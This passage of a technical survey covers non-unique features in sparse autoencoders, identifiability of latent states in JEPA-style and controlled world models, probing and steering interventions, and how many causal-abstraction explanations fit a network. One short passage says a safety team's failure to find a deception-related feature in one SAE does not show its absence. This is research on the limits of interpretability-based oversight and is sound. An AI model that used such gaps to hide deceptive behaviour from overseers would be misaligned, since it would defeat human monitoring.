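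For example, suppose k = 1, the two dictionary directions are the coordinate axes, and the activation is (1, 0.8). Keeping only the first coordinate leaves a squared error of 0.64, and keeping only the second leaves 1, so the first feature should be active. If we double the second coordinate and have the next layer halve it, the network behaves the same, but the activation becomes (1, 1.6). The squared errors are now 2.56 and 1, so the second feature should be active instead.

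With a ReLU SAE, T can change the penalty even when reconstruction is exact. The directions in TD generally don't have length 1, and restoring that length rescales the coefficients by different factors.

As with cosine similarity, exact symmetries can cause this problem in ReLU layers and attention values, but not in a residual stream with RMSNorm if we treat the gains consistently.

Delisle and Tan show that the weighting of errors can strongly affect an SAE. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction held 99.9% of the variance. Their SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Removing the direction before training and adding it back to the output afterwards reduced the error outside it by about a third. Across the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Agreement across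 the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the high-variance direction explains only part of the instability.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested a non-orthogonal T. They whitened the activations of two language models before training SAEs on them, but converted the reconstructions back before measuring the error. This kept the error weighting the same, so any effect had to come from the sparsity constraint or the course of training. For ReLU SAEs, whitening raised the accuracy of single-feature probes from 0.757 to 0.812 and lowered the variance explained from 81% to 77%. TopK SAEs showed similar changes. The experiment shows that coordinates can affect how well single features match known concepts, but it doesn't measure how many features changed.

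### Useful features that aren't unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activations, not a list of the features it truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. A feature can be useful without appearing in every run. One of the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared had a feature with no close match in the other. It was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. In the experiments on identifiable SAEs, the four versions detected known concepts in Pythia about equally well, scoring between 0.906 and 0.909, although their code overlap ranged from 0.375 to 0.631.

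This defence works for claims about one feature in one SAE, just as non-uniqueness doesn't affect claims about one network. It works less well when researchers want to build on each other's results. Song and colleagues point out that if features change between runs, researchers must name them again for every new SAE, and any account of how features interact in one SAE may not hold in another.

Claims that a feature is absent are weaker still. If a safety team searches one SAE for a deception-related feature and finds none, another run might still contain one, since a typical run misses many interpretable features that other runs find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends that researchers report how stable their features are across seeds and present them as one valid approximate decomposition.

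Plausible names aren't enough to show that features are real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of the resulting features still had explanations that scored well, but few of them reappeared across runs, so checking for recurrence revealed a problem that was not apparent from the explanations.

The same researchers also pooled features from many runs and used the most common ones to initialise a new SAE, which was more stable and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Pooling can remove differences caused by the random seed, but not a bias that every run shares. For example, a "blue square" feature could appear in every large SAE because the sparsity objective favours one active feature over separate ones for "blue" and "square".

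## Latent states in world models

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector separately. A world model also learns how one state leads to the next, which gives researchers more evidence for telling latent variables apart. Two variables that look alike in individual states may change at different speeds or respond to different actions.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

For video, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) encodes each frame as a vector and is trained to make the vectors of related frames predictable from one another. Training doesn't use a decoder to rebuild the picture, so the model doesn't have to predict detail that is difficult to predict and of little use, such as the grain of the table in a video of a cup and a knife. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every frame the same vector, so training must also prevent this collapse.

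LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents collapse with a loss term that pushes the distribution of the vectors towards a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The rest of the loss is the average squared distance between the vectors of two related frames.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, worked out what an encoder must represent if it minimises this loss. In their Gaussian world, the true latent variables z are independent standard Gaussians that all change at the same rate:

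z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η.

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's successive values. An unknown function g turns z into an observation, and h(z) is the encoder's output for that observation. If h(z) has a standard Gaussian distribution, the loss for N latent variables is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. It reaches this minimum only when h(z) = Qz for some orthogonal matrix Q.

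Reconstruction with a flexible decoder leaves any smooth invertible map possible. Here only rotations and reflections remain, even though g may be highly nonlinear.

### Why the most predictable features are linear

When the units have a fixed variance, bringing successive vectors closer together is the same as raising the correlation between them. The encoder therefore has to find the functions of the state that are most strongly correlated from one frame to the next.

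Suppose ρ = 0.9, and let c and k be the standardised positions of the cup and the knife. Then c has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. The corresponding correlation is 0.81 for both the standardised square, (c² − 1)/√2, and the product ck, and 0.729 for the standardised cubic, (c³ − 3c)/√6.

These are examples of Hermite polynomials. Any function of Gaussian variables with finite variance is a sum of such terms, and terms of different degrees are uncorrelated, even between frames. A term of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ with its next value. If fractions w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of a unit's variance come from degrees 1, 2, 3 and so on, the unit's correlation is

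w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + ….

A unit's correlation can't exceed ρ, and it equals ρ only if all the unit's variance has degree 1. For example, if ρ is 0.9, a unit whose variance is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.882. In the best representation, every unit is therefore a weighted sum of the true variables. Because the units are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the matrix of weights must be orthogonal.

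This rules out the swirl that a Gaussian prior allows, because the swirled coordinates are nonlinear functions of c and k and so are harder to predict. Ordinary rotations remain possible, since (c + k)/√2 also has a correlation of 0.9 and is no harder to predict than c or k.

Training never reaches the exact minimum of the loss. If the loss exceeds its minimum by a small amount δ, and the units are almost uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average squared distance between h(z) and some Qz is at most about δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). This bound is 5.6δ for ρ = 0.9 and 51δ for ρ = 0.99. It is weaker when successive frames are very similar, because quadratic features are then almost as predictable as linear ones.

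### Worlds that aren't Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds whose latent variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change with additive noise. They require the encoder's units to be uncorrelated with variance 1. If every optimal encoder is then linear in the true variables, those variables must be Gaussian. ICA, by contrast, fails when the variables are Gaussian.

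The proof treats time as continuous. For a variable with density p, the slowest-changing function φ satisfies

K(φ″ + (log p)′φ′) = −λφ,

where K measures how fast the variable diffuses and λ how fast φ changes. If φ is a straight line, φ″ is zero and φ′ is constant, so (log p)′ must also be a straight line. Only a Gaussian density has this property.

The converse rules out exact linear recovery, but approximate recovery may still be possible. Suppose a cup moves at random along a shelf, with its position c ranging from 0 to 1, and spends equal time everywhere. The slowest-changing function of c is cos(πc), which barely changes as the cup moves near either end. It is still reasonable to name a unit that encodes this function "cup position", and a linear readout from it explains 98.6% of the variance in c. Klindt and colleagues note that, for a single variable of this kind, the slowest-changing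 function always increases or always decreases, so it preserves the order of the values up to reversal.

In *Identifiability Without Gaussianity*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) estimated the loss for seven simulated physical systems. They calculated the best Gaussian representation without training an encoder. Its R², the share of variance that a linear map explains, was about 0.90 for the smooth systems and 0.99 for the two chaotic ones.

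How a variable changes over time matters as much as its distribution. If a Gaussian variable tends to change sign at every step, so that z′ = −0.9z plus noise, its correlation with its next value is −0.9, while the same correlation for its square is +0.81. The square would then score better under LeJEPA's objective. A model with a learned predictor can avoid this problem because the predictor can reverse the sign.

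### Random walks and purposeful movement

Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated worlds with 2 to 4,096 latent variables. An invertible network scrambled the variables, and the encoder had a matching architecture that could undo the scrambling. R² stayed above 0.999 up to 2,048 dimensions. At 4,096 it fell to 0.66, but rose to 0.9994 when the batch size was increased from 256 to 1,024. The scrambling was moderate, since a linear map from the raw observations already explained 73% to 78% of the variance.

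They also trained encoders on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian random walk, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.99. When the images came from a trained policy moving the arm towards targets, R² never exceeded 0.5.

That figure measures how well the true angles explain the learned units. The fit was better in the reverse direction. With images eight frames apart, linear readouts from the units recovered the two angles with R² of 0.80 and 0.78. The units therefore still carried much of the state, along with a lot that was not linear in the angles.

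The policy data broke several assumptions, so the result can't show that non-Gaussian angles were the cause. The joints also moved at different speeds, with correlations over eight frames of 0.992 for the slower joint and 0.982 for the faster one. Even in a Gaussian world, a quadratic function of the slower joint would then have a correlation of 0.984, slightly higher than the faster joint's.

In another test, the researchers gave the encoder the wrong number of units for a world with eight latent variables. An encoder with too few units kept part of the state intact and dropped the rest. The effective dimension of the encoder's output matched the number of units up to eight, but was lower than the number of units beyond that. Someone without labels could use this to estimate the number of latent variables, much as control engineers use the rank of the Hankel matrix.

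### Adding actions

A robot's world model must also predict what different actions would do. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study a state that follows

z(t+1) = Az(t) + Ba(t) + noise,

where a is the action. The model sees the state only through an unknown invertible function. It learns an encoder h and a predictor F, which takes the encoded state y and an action. Under two conditions, every optimal model has h(z) = Qz and

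F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa.

Because the inverse of an orthogonal matrix Q is its transpose, QAQᵀ and QB are Kalman's TAT⁻¹ and TB with T restricted to rotations and reflections. A researcher can read the eigenvalues of A from the learned transition matrix because they are the same for every Q, but the matrix's individual entries depend on Q.

The theorem assumes that the true variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If the cup and the knife tend to move together, standardising the state to meet this assumption mixes their positions, so the learned units can differ from the physical positions by more than a rotation.

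The rotation is harmless for many planning tasks. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner chooses the same actions in either set of coordinates if its costs depend only on quantities that rotations preserve. For example, a robot that must reproduce a target picture can encode the picture and minimise the distance to that encoding, because rotations preserve distance. But to keep the knife still, the planner needs to know which direction in the learned space represents the knife, since a penalty on movement of the second unit would restrain a mixture of the two objects.

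#### The representation margin

The first condition prevents nonlinear features from replacing the true variables. Let R be the covariance of Az + Ba, the part of the next state that a model can predict. The representation margin is the smallest eigenvalue of R minus the square of the largest, and the theorem requires it to be positive.

If two independent variables without actions have decay rates of 0.9 and 0.5, R has eigenvalues 0.81 and 0.25, and the margin is 0.25 − 0.656 = −0.406. The theorem gives no guarantee in this case, because a model can predict 65.6% of the variance of the slow variable's standardised square but only 25% of the variance of the fast variable. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, the margin is 0.7225 − 0.656 = 0.066, which meets the theorem's condition. The condition requires the lower rate to exceed the square of the higher one, which is 0.81 in both examples.

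Klindt and colleagues observed the corresponding failure in LeJEPA. When the rates differed too much, the encoder learned the quadratic function of the slow variable instead of the fast variable. This is worse than a rotation because a probe can't recover a variable that is missing from the representation.

A negative margin doesn't always produce this outcome. A vector with an exactly Gaussian distribution can't contain both a variable and its square. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the error changed smoothly as the margin passed through zero.

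Actions can raise the margin. Suppose the actions are random pushes, independent of the state, that contribute 0.49 to the variance of the fast variable in the first example. The model receives each push as an input, so the smaller eigenvalue rises from 0.25 to 0.74 and the margin becomes 0.084.

#### The excitation margin

The second condition concerns how much the actions vary once the state is known. The excitation margin is the variance that remains in the direction where the actions vary least. If this margin is zero, a model may be unable to separate the effect of the action from what would have happened anyway.

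For example, suppose a cup's distance from the centre of a shelf shrinks by itself to 0.9 of its value at each step, and a robot always pushes the cup inwards by another 0.4 of the distance at the start of the step. In the recordings, the distance halves at each step. A model in which the distance halves by itself and pushes do nothing fits them equally well. If the robot varies its pushes at random, the two models make different predictions.

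Any amount of variation is enough in theory, but small amounts leave the estimate fragile. If the random part of each action has variance σ², Zhang and colleagues can construct predictors whose error on more varied actions, with variance 1, is 1/σ² times their training error. For σ = 0.1, this is a hundredfold increase. A low training error can therefore be misleading, though a trained predictor need not be this bad.

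In simulations with four nonlinear observation functions, models trained without random variation predicted the effects of the usual actions accurately but those of other actions badly. They couldn't estimate A and B separately. More variation improved both estimates, and enough of it nearly eliminated the planning errors.

Like the Reacher results, this suggests that recordings of a skilled agent can be poor evidence about its world, because the agent visits few unusual states and seldom tries unusual actions. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* shows that a single trajectory almost surely identifies a linear system only if the system's matrix is dense, although researchers often assume this holds for linear systems in general. A world of separate objects tends to have a sparse matrix, so a single recording may not identify it.

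### Using observations to remove the rotation

Zheng and colleagues' method, DSReg, starts with a representation that is correct up to a rotation. It then examines which observed variables, such as pixels, each unit affects.

Suppose the cup's position affects 30 pixels and the knife's position affects 20 others. If one unit, c, represents the cup and another, k, represents the knife, there are 50 links between units and pixels. Rotating these units into (c + k)/√2 and (c − k)/√2 gives 100 links, because each new unit affects all 50 pixels. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links. The household robot can then slide the cup by changing one unit, without moving the knife.

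Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest links recovers each variable up to order and sign, under two further assumptions.

- **Structural Diversity:** No two latent variables affect exactly the same set of observed variables. One set may contain another, so a lamp that brightens the whole picture is allowed.
- **No cancellation:** The effects of several latent variables on one observed variable can't cancel in every scene. If a pixel's brightness is exactly c + k, changing (c − k)/√2 leaves it the same, and the mixture hides a link.

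Any linear readout of two or more variables violates the second assumption. The first engineer's dial is an example, since it shows the sum of two levels. In tests with exactly linear observations, DSReg returned mixed units, but a nonlinear share of about 10% was enough to raise its recovery score above 0.9.

In practice, the method estimates the links by regressing observations on units among groups of similar examples. It minimises the sum of the absolute effects, which is easier to optimise than a count. The results below are average correlations between the true variables and their matched units, where 1 means every unit represents one variable.

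| Images | Before DSReg | After DSReg |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured regions of varying brightness | 0.625 | 0.958 |
| Objects that move in separate lanes | 0.591 | 0.961 |
| 3DShapes, with Gaussian variables | 0.640 | 0.921 |

Principal component analysis and ICA left the units nearly as mixed as before, which the theory of Gaussian variables predicts. A linear readout from all the units works equally well before and after DSReg, so DSReg helps only in tasks that restrict a model to a few units. In one such test, the R² of predictions five steps ahead rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

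Structural Diversity is a demanding condition for pictures because an object's set of pixels includes every pixel it can ever affect. If the cup and the knife can both reach any part of the table, they may affect the same set. The lanes in the second benchmark prevent this. The horizontal and vertical positions of a single cup also affect the same pixels. When two variables affect the same set, DSReg recovers them only as a block, such as "cup position".

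### What different speeds add

Zheng and colleagues claim that no criterion based on the distribution of the representation can remove the rotation. This is correct for single Gaussian states, and also for successive states if all the variables share one decay rate, as their theorem assumes. The learned transition matrix is then ρI, which is unchanged by any rotation Q because Q(ρI)Qᵀ = ρI.

The claim fails when the rates differ. Suppose c has rate 0.9 and k has rate 0.85, which passes the representation margin, and the learned units are (c + k)/√2 and (c − k)/√2. The learned transition matrix has rows (0.875, 0.025) and (0.025, 0.875). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and projecting the units onto them recovers c and k, up to order and sign. This recovery uses only the joint distribution of successive representations, without any information about pixels.

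Klindt and colleagues describe an older method that also uses differences in rate, extracting the variables one at a time from slowest to fastest. They note that it accumulates errors and works poorly with many variables. Eigenvectors are also harder to estimate accurately when rates are similar. In the example, the eigenvalues differ by only 0.05, so an error of 0.005 in the estimated coupling between the two modes would rotate the recovered axes by about 6 degrees.

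The eigenvectors define modes, the same variables as in the modal form. These correspond to the cup and the knife only if neither object influences the other. If a spring joined two otherwise identical objects, the modes would be their average position and their separation. Modes are convenient for forecasting, but a robot that must move only the cup needs different variables. Like the two tanks in series, a frictionless sliding block, whose state is its position and velocity, doesn't have two separate modes.

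Actions can be a better guide, because a controlled world model also learns QB. If one motor moves only the cup and another moves only the knife, B is diagonal, and the two columns of QB point along the cup and knife directions in the learned space. Someone who knows what each motor does can use these columns to undo the rotation. This works even if the decay rates are equal or the objects affect the same pixels. Two motors that push a cup sideways and forwards could separate its two coordinates, which DSReg can't do from pixel sets. The names are reliable only if the claim about the motors is correct.

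### Other ways to fix the coordinates

Many inputs affect a variable only indirectly, as when a force changes a block's velocity and the velocity then changes its position. *Identifiable Representation and Model Learning for Latent Dynamic Systems* (Zhang and Xie, 2024) handles this by requiring the learned dynamics to have the companion form. In this form, the input enters only the last variable, and each other variable takes the next one's value a step later. For a linear system with one input, Zhang and Xie prove that minimising prediction error recovers the companion variables up to one shared scale factor, and the transition matrix A exactly.

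The proof doesn't need Gaussian variables or noise. It assumes that each observation reveals the whole state, that the number of variables is known and that the experimenter can vary the input in every state. Let τ be the function that converts true variables into learned ones. Perfect prediction requires

τ(Az + Bu) = Âτ(z) + B̂u

for every state z and input u, where Â and B̂ are the learned matrices. The slope of τ at the next state can't depend on u, so it is constant along the direction B. Applying inputs over several steps extends this to AB, A²B and so on. These directions span the whole space when the system is controllable, so τ must be linear, apart from a possible constant. The fixed zeros and ones in the matrices then rule out every linear map except a uniform scaling, and a further condition on A removes the constant.

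The companion coordinates are unique, but a convention determines them. For a block of mass m with position d and velocity v, they are md and m(d + v), and neither is the velocity. *Tracking control of latent dynamic systems with application to spacecraft attitude control* (2024) extends this line of work to continuous time. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider identify linear, switching and nonlinear dynamics using contrastive learning, which trains a model to distinguish related observations from unrelated ones.

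In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) learn latent coordinates for an existing video model without changing its weights. They train a small network on the model's internal representations, using time or control signals as extra labels. If those labels change the latent variables' distributions in sufficiently varied ways, nonlinear ICA theory guarantees that the variables can be recovered up to reordering and a separate invertible function of each. This removes the rotational ambiguity without requiring the variables to be Gaussian.

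The experiments mostly recover blocks of variables, a weaker result than the theorem's conclusion. In a simulated falling-body system, they recovered exactly which variables influence which others at the next step. In a simulated walking robot, the model predicted the direction and timing of responses to control changes it hadn't seen in training.

Dobrin and Chmiel, of the company ARYA Labs, propose symbolic world models built from a registry of known physical laws. They prove exact recovery for any distribution of states, provided some combination of laws in the registry equals the true dynamics. This is the strongest form of grey-box identification. The physical variables have names because the engineer supplied them along with the laws, so the theorem doesn't help anyone who doesn't yet know what the variables are.

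Nearly all the experiments so far use simulated or rendered worlds. Zheng and colleagues say they haven't tested DSReg on a physical robot, and Dobrin and Chmiel studied only computed systems. The main exception is a test of LeJEPA on ImageNet-X, a set of photographs with annotated properties. Linear probes on a LeJEPA encoder identified these properties with an average accuracy of 0.677, compared with 0.656 for DINOv2, which was trained on far more data. This supports the prediction that LeJEPA makes such properties linearly readable, but nobody knows the true latent variables of the photographs, so the test can't show that the encoder recovered them up to a rotation.

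## What a name can refer to when the axes are arbitrary

Arbitrary axes needn't stop us from using names such as "slow tank level" and "cup position", because these names can refer to quantities that we could define without coordinates. The argument against unique names depends on the assumption that names refer to coordinates.

### Finding one quantity in every realisation

Suppose a cart rolls along a track without friction. The input u is a push and the output is the cart's position. One engineer stores the position d and the velocity v, in distance per step:

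d(t+1) = d(t) + v(t), v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t).

Another engineer stores the cart's position d and e = d + v, its position one step later. Neither coordinate is the velocity v, but e − d always equals v.

Any linear readout follows the same rule as a linear probe. When the state x becomes Tx, the readout's weights w become wT⁻¹ and its value stays the same. The weights for velocity are (0, 1) in the first model and (−1, 1) in the second.

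The second engineer can find these weights without seeing the first model. Velocity is the change in position over the next step, so its weights are CA − C in any realisation. By Kalman's theorem, every minimal realisation has exactly one set of weights that computes this readout.

Other quantities require labelled examples. If someone measures the slow tank's level in n situations whose states are linearly independent, the measurements determine all n weights. Training a linear probe estimates the weights in the same way, usually with many more examples than weights and with some error.

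### What a readout leaves open

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already thought of. The cabinet's state has readouts for the slow level, the total, and 0.3 times the slow level plus twice the fast level. All three keep their values in every minimal realisation, so this invariance can't make the slow level a better candidate for a name than the arbitrary mixture.

Concepts that vary together are also hard to separate. Suppose an engineer pours one jug and starts recording the cabinet's state ten minutes later. By then the slow tank holds 0.349 litres and the fast tank 0.001, so the slow level and the total differ by less than 0.3%. A probe trained on these recordings could have learned either quantity. Which one it learned would become obvious only after the engineer poured another jug.

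In non-minimal models, different readouts can agree exactly. Suppose the cabinet also contains a copy of the slow tank that fills and drains at the same rates but never affects the dial. A readout of the slow level could put all its weight on the original, all on the copy, or some on each. All of these readouts are correct in every state the inputs can reach, but changing the copy's level would not move the dial.

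Probes can therefore find information that a network never uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour doesn't change, yet a probe can read the gender perfectly. They note that ordinary networks often have directions that separate inputs by a property irrelevant to the task. Probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found a great deal of information in network activations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns researchers to consider carefully what its presence shows.

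### Why an intervention needs more than a readout

A researcher can test whether a network uses a quantity by changing it and watching the output. But a readout alone doesn't determine what change to make. In the first engineer's model, the dial shows the slow level plus the fast level, and many different changes to the two levels would raise that total by one litre.

| Where the litre goes | Change in slow level | Change in fast level | Change in dial at once | Change in dial three minutes later |
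|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tank only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.729 |
| Half to each tank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.427 |
| Fast tank only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |

The instruction "increase the total by 1" is incomplete until someone says what to hold fixed. If we hold the fast level fixed, we get the first row. The second engineer, who calls the same total the front level, would naturally hold the back level fixed. The back level is the slow level minus the fast level, so this gives the second row. Both engineers have the same readout, and their models predict the same effect for every change to the state, but they mean different changes by "increase the total by 1".

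Adding a vector v to the state, as in steering, changes the readout by wv and the output k steps later by CAᵏv. Requiring wv = 1 puts one condition on the n entries of v, so n − 1 of them remain free.

v is commonly chosen to point in the direction of the probe's weights, but the result then depends on the units. With weights of (1, 1), this rule adds half a litre to each tank, as in the second row. If the first engineer instead measures the fast tank in half-litres, the weights become (1, 0.5), and the same rule adds 0.8 litres to the slow tank and 0.2 to the fast one. The dial still rises by 1 immediately, but three minutes later it is 0.608 higher instead of 0.427.

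Setting a variable to a fixed value also depends on the coordinates. For the first engineer, "empty the slow tank" is a simple instruction. In the second engineer's coordinates, it means setting the front level to half the difference between the current front and back levels, and the back level to minus that amount. These values depend on the current state, and the back level must be negative whenever the fast tank contains water.

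Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out which changes of coordinates avoid this problem. They divide the latent units into blocks and assume that each block represents one concept. After the change, each concept should still depend on its own group of units, and setting that group to fixed values should still set the concept. They prove that the only changes guaranteed to preserve both properties, for every set of concepts built on those blocks, are invertible changes within each block followed by a reordering of the units.

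A change that mixes blocks may be harmless for particular concepts, but whenever such a change is allowed, there is some set of concepts for which it fails. Suppose one block holds a cup's horizontal and vertical positions and another holds a knife's. If we rotate the two cup coordinates into each other, we can still move the cup without moving the knife, as long as we set both cup coordinates together. The theorem supports naming the whole block "cup position", but it assumes that we already know which units belong to the block.

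### Many explanations pass the same causal tests

A causal test in interpretability usually compares a network with a simple algorithm whose variables have names. For example, a person adding 27 and 64 gets 11 from the last digits, writes 1 and carries 1. To test whether a network also computes a carry, a researcher runs it on 18 + 11, which needs no carry, and copies the part of its activations that supposedly holds the carry into the run on 27 + 64. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that give the predicted answer the interchange intervention accuracy. If the network and the algorithm respond alike to all such swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

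In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard asked whether tests like this leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

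The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections, and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, so that the labels correctly predicted one another from layer to layer. The circuits had an average of 536 valid labellings each, about 45,500 in total. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

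As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% did in the algorithm-first search.

These counts exaggerate the practical problem somewhat. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so a wrong label has few chances to fail. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the decline stopped at about four gates. But the problem also appears in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

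#### Evidence from language models

Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, checked every subset of some small groups of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire had changed a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", the intermediate step in the reasoning, by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz used similar riddles and three smaller models. For each riddle, he chose 12 neurons and overwrote their values with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred that answer to the correct one. Overwriting random neurons never had this effect.

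The full group was rarely necessary. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, and in 17 of the 28 cases he found two subsets with no neurons in common that each changed the preference. This happened more often when the model was less confident in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after looking at some of the data. So "these 12 neurons" is a poor name for the mechanism, but the model doesn't necessarily have two rival algorithms, because both subsets might contribute to the same computation.

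In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for that more reassuring possibility. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, using rare words in some prompts and common words in others. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with one kind of word also worked for the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the extraction method samples from a set of interchangeable circuits.

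*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher who finds several circuits for one behaviour therefore needs to check whether they do the same thing, for example by testing each one on the inputs used to find the others.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The tests above matched variables to individual neurons or groups of neurons. Many networks spread information across neurons, so researchers often apply an alignment map first. The map converts a hidden vector to new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of those coordinates between two runs, and the inverse map converts the result back. A popular method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation to use as the map.

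Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such tests become empty if the map can be any invertible function. Under their assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden vectors.
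- In every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses the fact that each hidden vector comes from only one input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore compute, from the hidden vector, the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, these values may form a combination that no real input produces. The inverse map can send that combination to a hidden vector that gives the answer the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. The map therefore contains the algorithm, regardless of what the network computes.

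Experiments showed that training can find such maps. In one task, a language model reads that two people found something and one gave it away, and the model must name the recipient. With nonlinear maps, the researchers reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, even though these models can't do the task. Rotations and reflections approached this accuracy only in the fully trained model.

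But the nonlinear maps had low accuracy on names that hadn't appeared in training. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists for the inputs under study, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

### Restricting the maps and adding tests

One response is to allow only simple alignment maps. The next layer of a network usually begins by taking weighted sums, so the network could easily read any variable that a linear map can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest linear maps when a researcher has reason to think the relevant features are linear, but offer no general rule. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the maps further, to linear maps that can't lengthen any vector, but acknowledges that alignments between a network and an algorithm are still not unique.

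Research on parasite features shows that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose a model's state contains two unrelated numbers, g and n. The model never uses g, which is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. When n is positive, it makes the next verb plural. Every subject in the test is singular, so n is always −1. If a researcher changes g and holds n fixed, the model's output does not change.

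A linear map can instead use g and n − g as coordinates. Changing g from −1 to 1 while holding n − g fixed raises n from −1 to 1, and the verb becomes plural. Changing g from 1 to −1 lowers n from −1 to −3, and the verb stays singular. Every swap between a man and a woman therefore fits the rule "men take singular verbs and women take plural verbs", although the model doesn't use that rule. The error comes from holding n − g fixed instead of n, as with the litre of water in the cabinet.

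Rotating the axes gives only limited protection against the false rule. If we turn the two axes by 45 degrees and swap the coordinate that combines g and n, n rises only to 0, which isn't enough for the false rule to pass the test. But if the number the model ignores ranged from −2 to 2, the same swap would bring n to 1. The scale of that ignored number could therefore decide whether the false rule passes.

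Sutter, Yao and colleagues produced this false rule in a real language model, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In a more plausible case, the same kind of map let them control the carry when Llama 3.1 8B added two-digit numbers. But within the plane they found, prompts with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the model's answer changed along the perpendicular direction. Removing the whole plane reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use the plane to carry, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

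A second response is to require more than successful swaps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) draws on three conditions from the philosophy of representation. A part of a system represents a property if it carries information about that property, the system uses that information for its task, and the part could misrepresent the property. The gender neuron carries information, but the system does not use that information for its task.

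Yavuz found neurons that matter to the output but seem to fail the first condition. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model depended on them, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular city, and a comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this.

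Geiger and colleagues accept that, if we allow any map, every network implements every suitable algorithm, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We rarely want to explain only the inputs we have tested, so a good explanation should also predict what happens on new ones. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. A poor explanation is less likely to succeed on new inputs than on the training examples, but two algorithms can still generalise equally well.

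### Black and white, or mine and theirs

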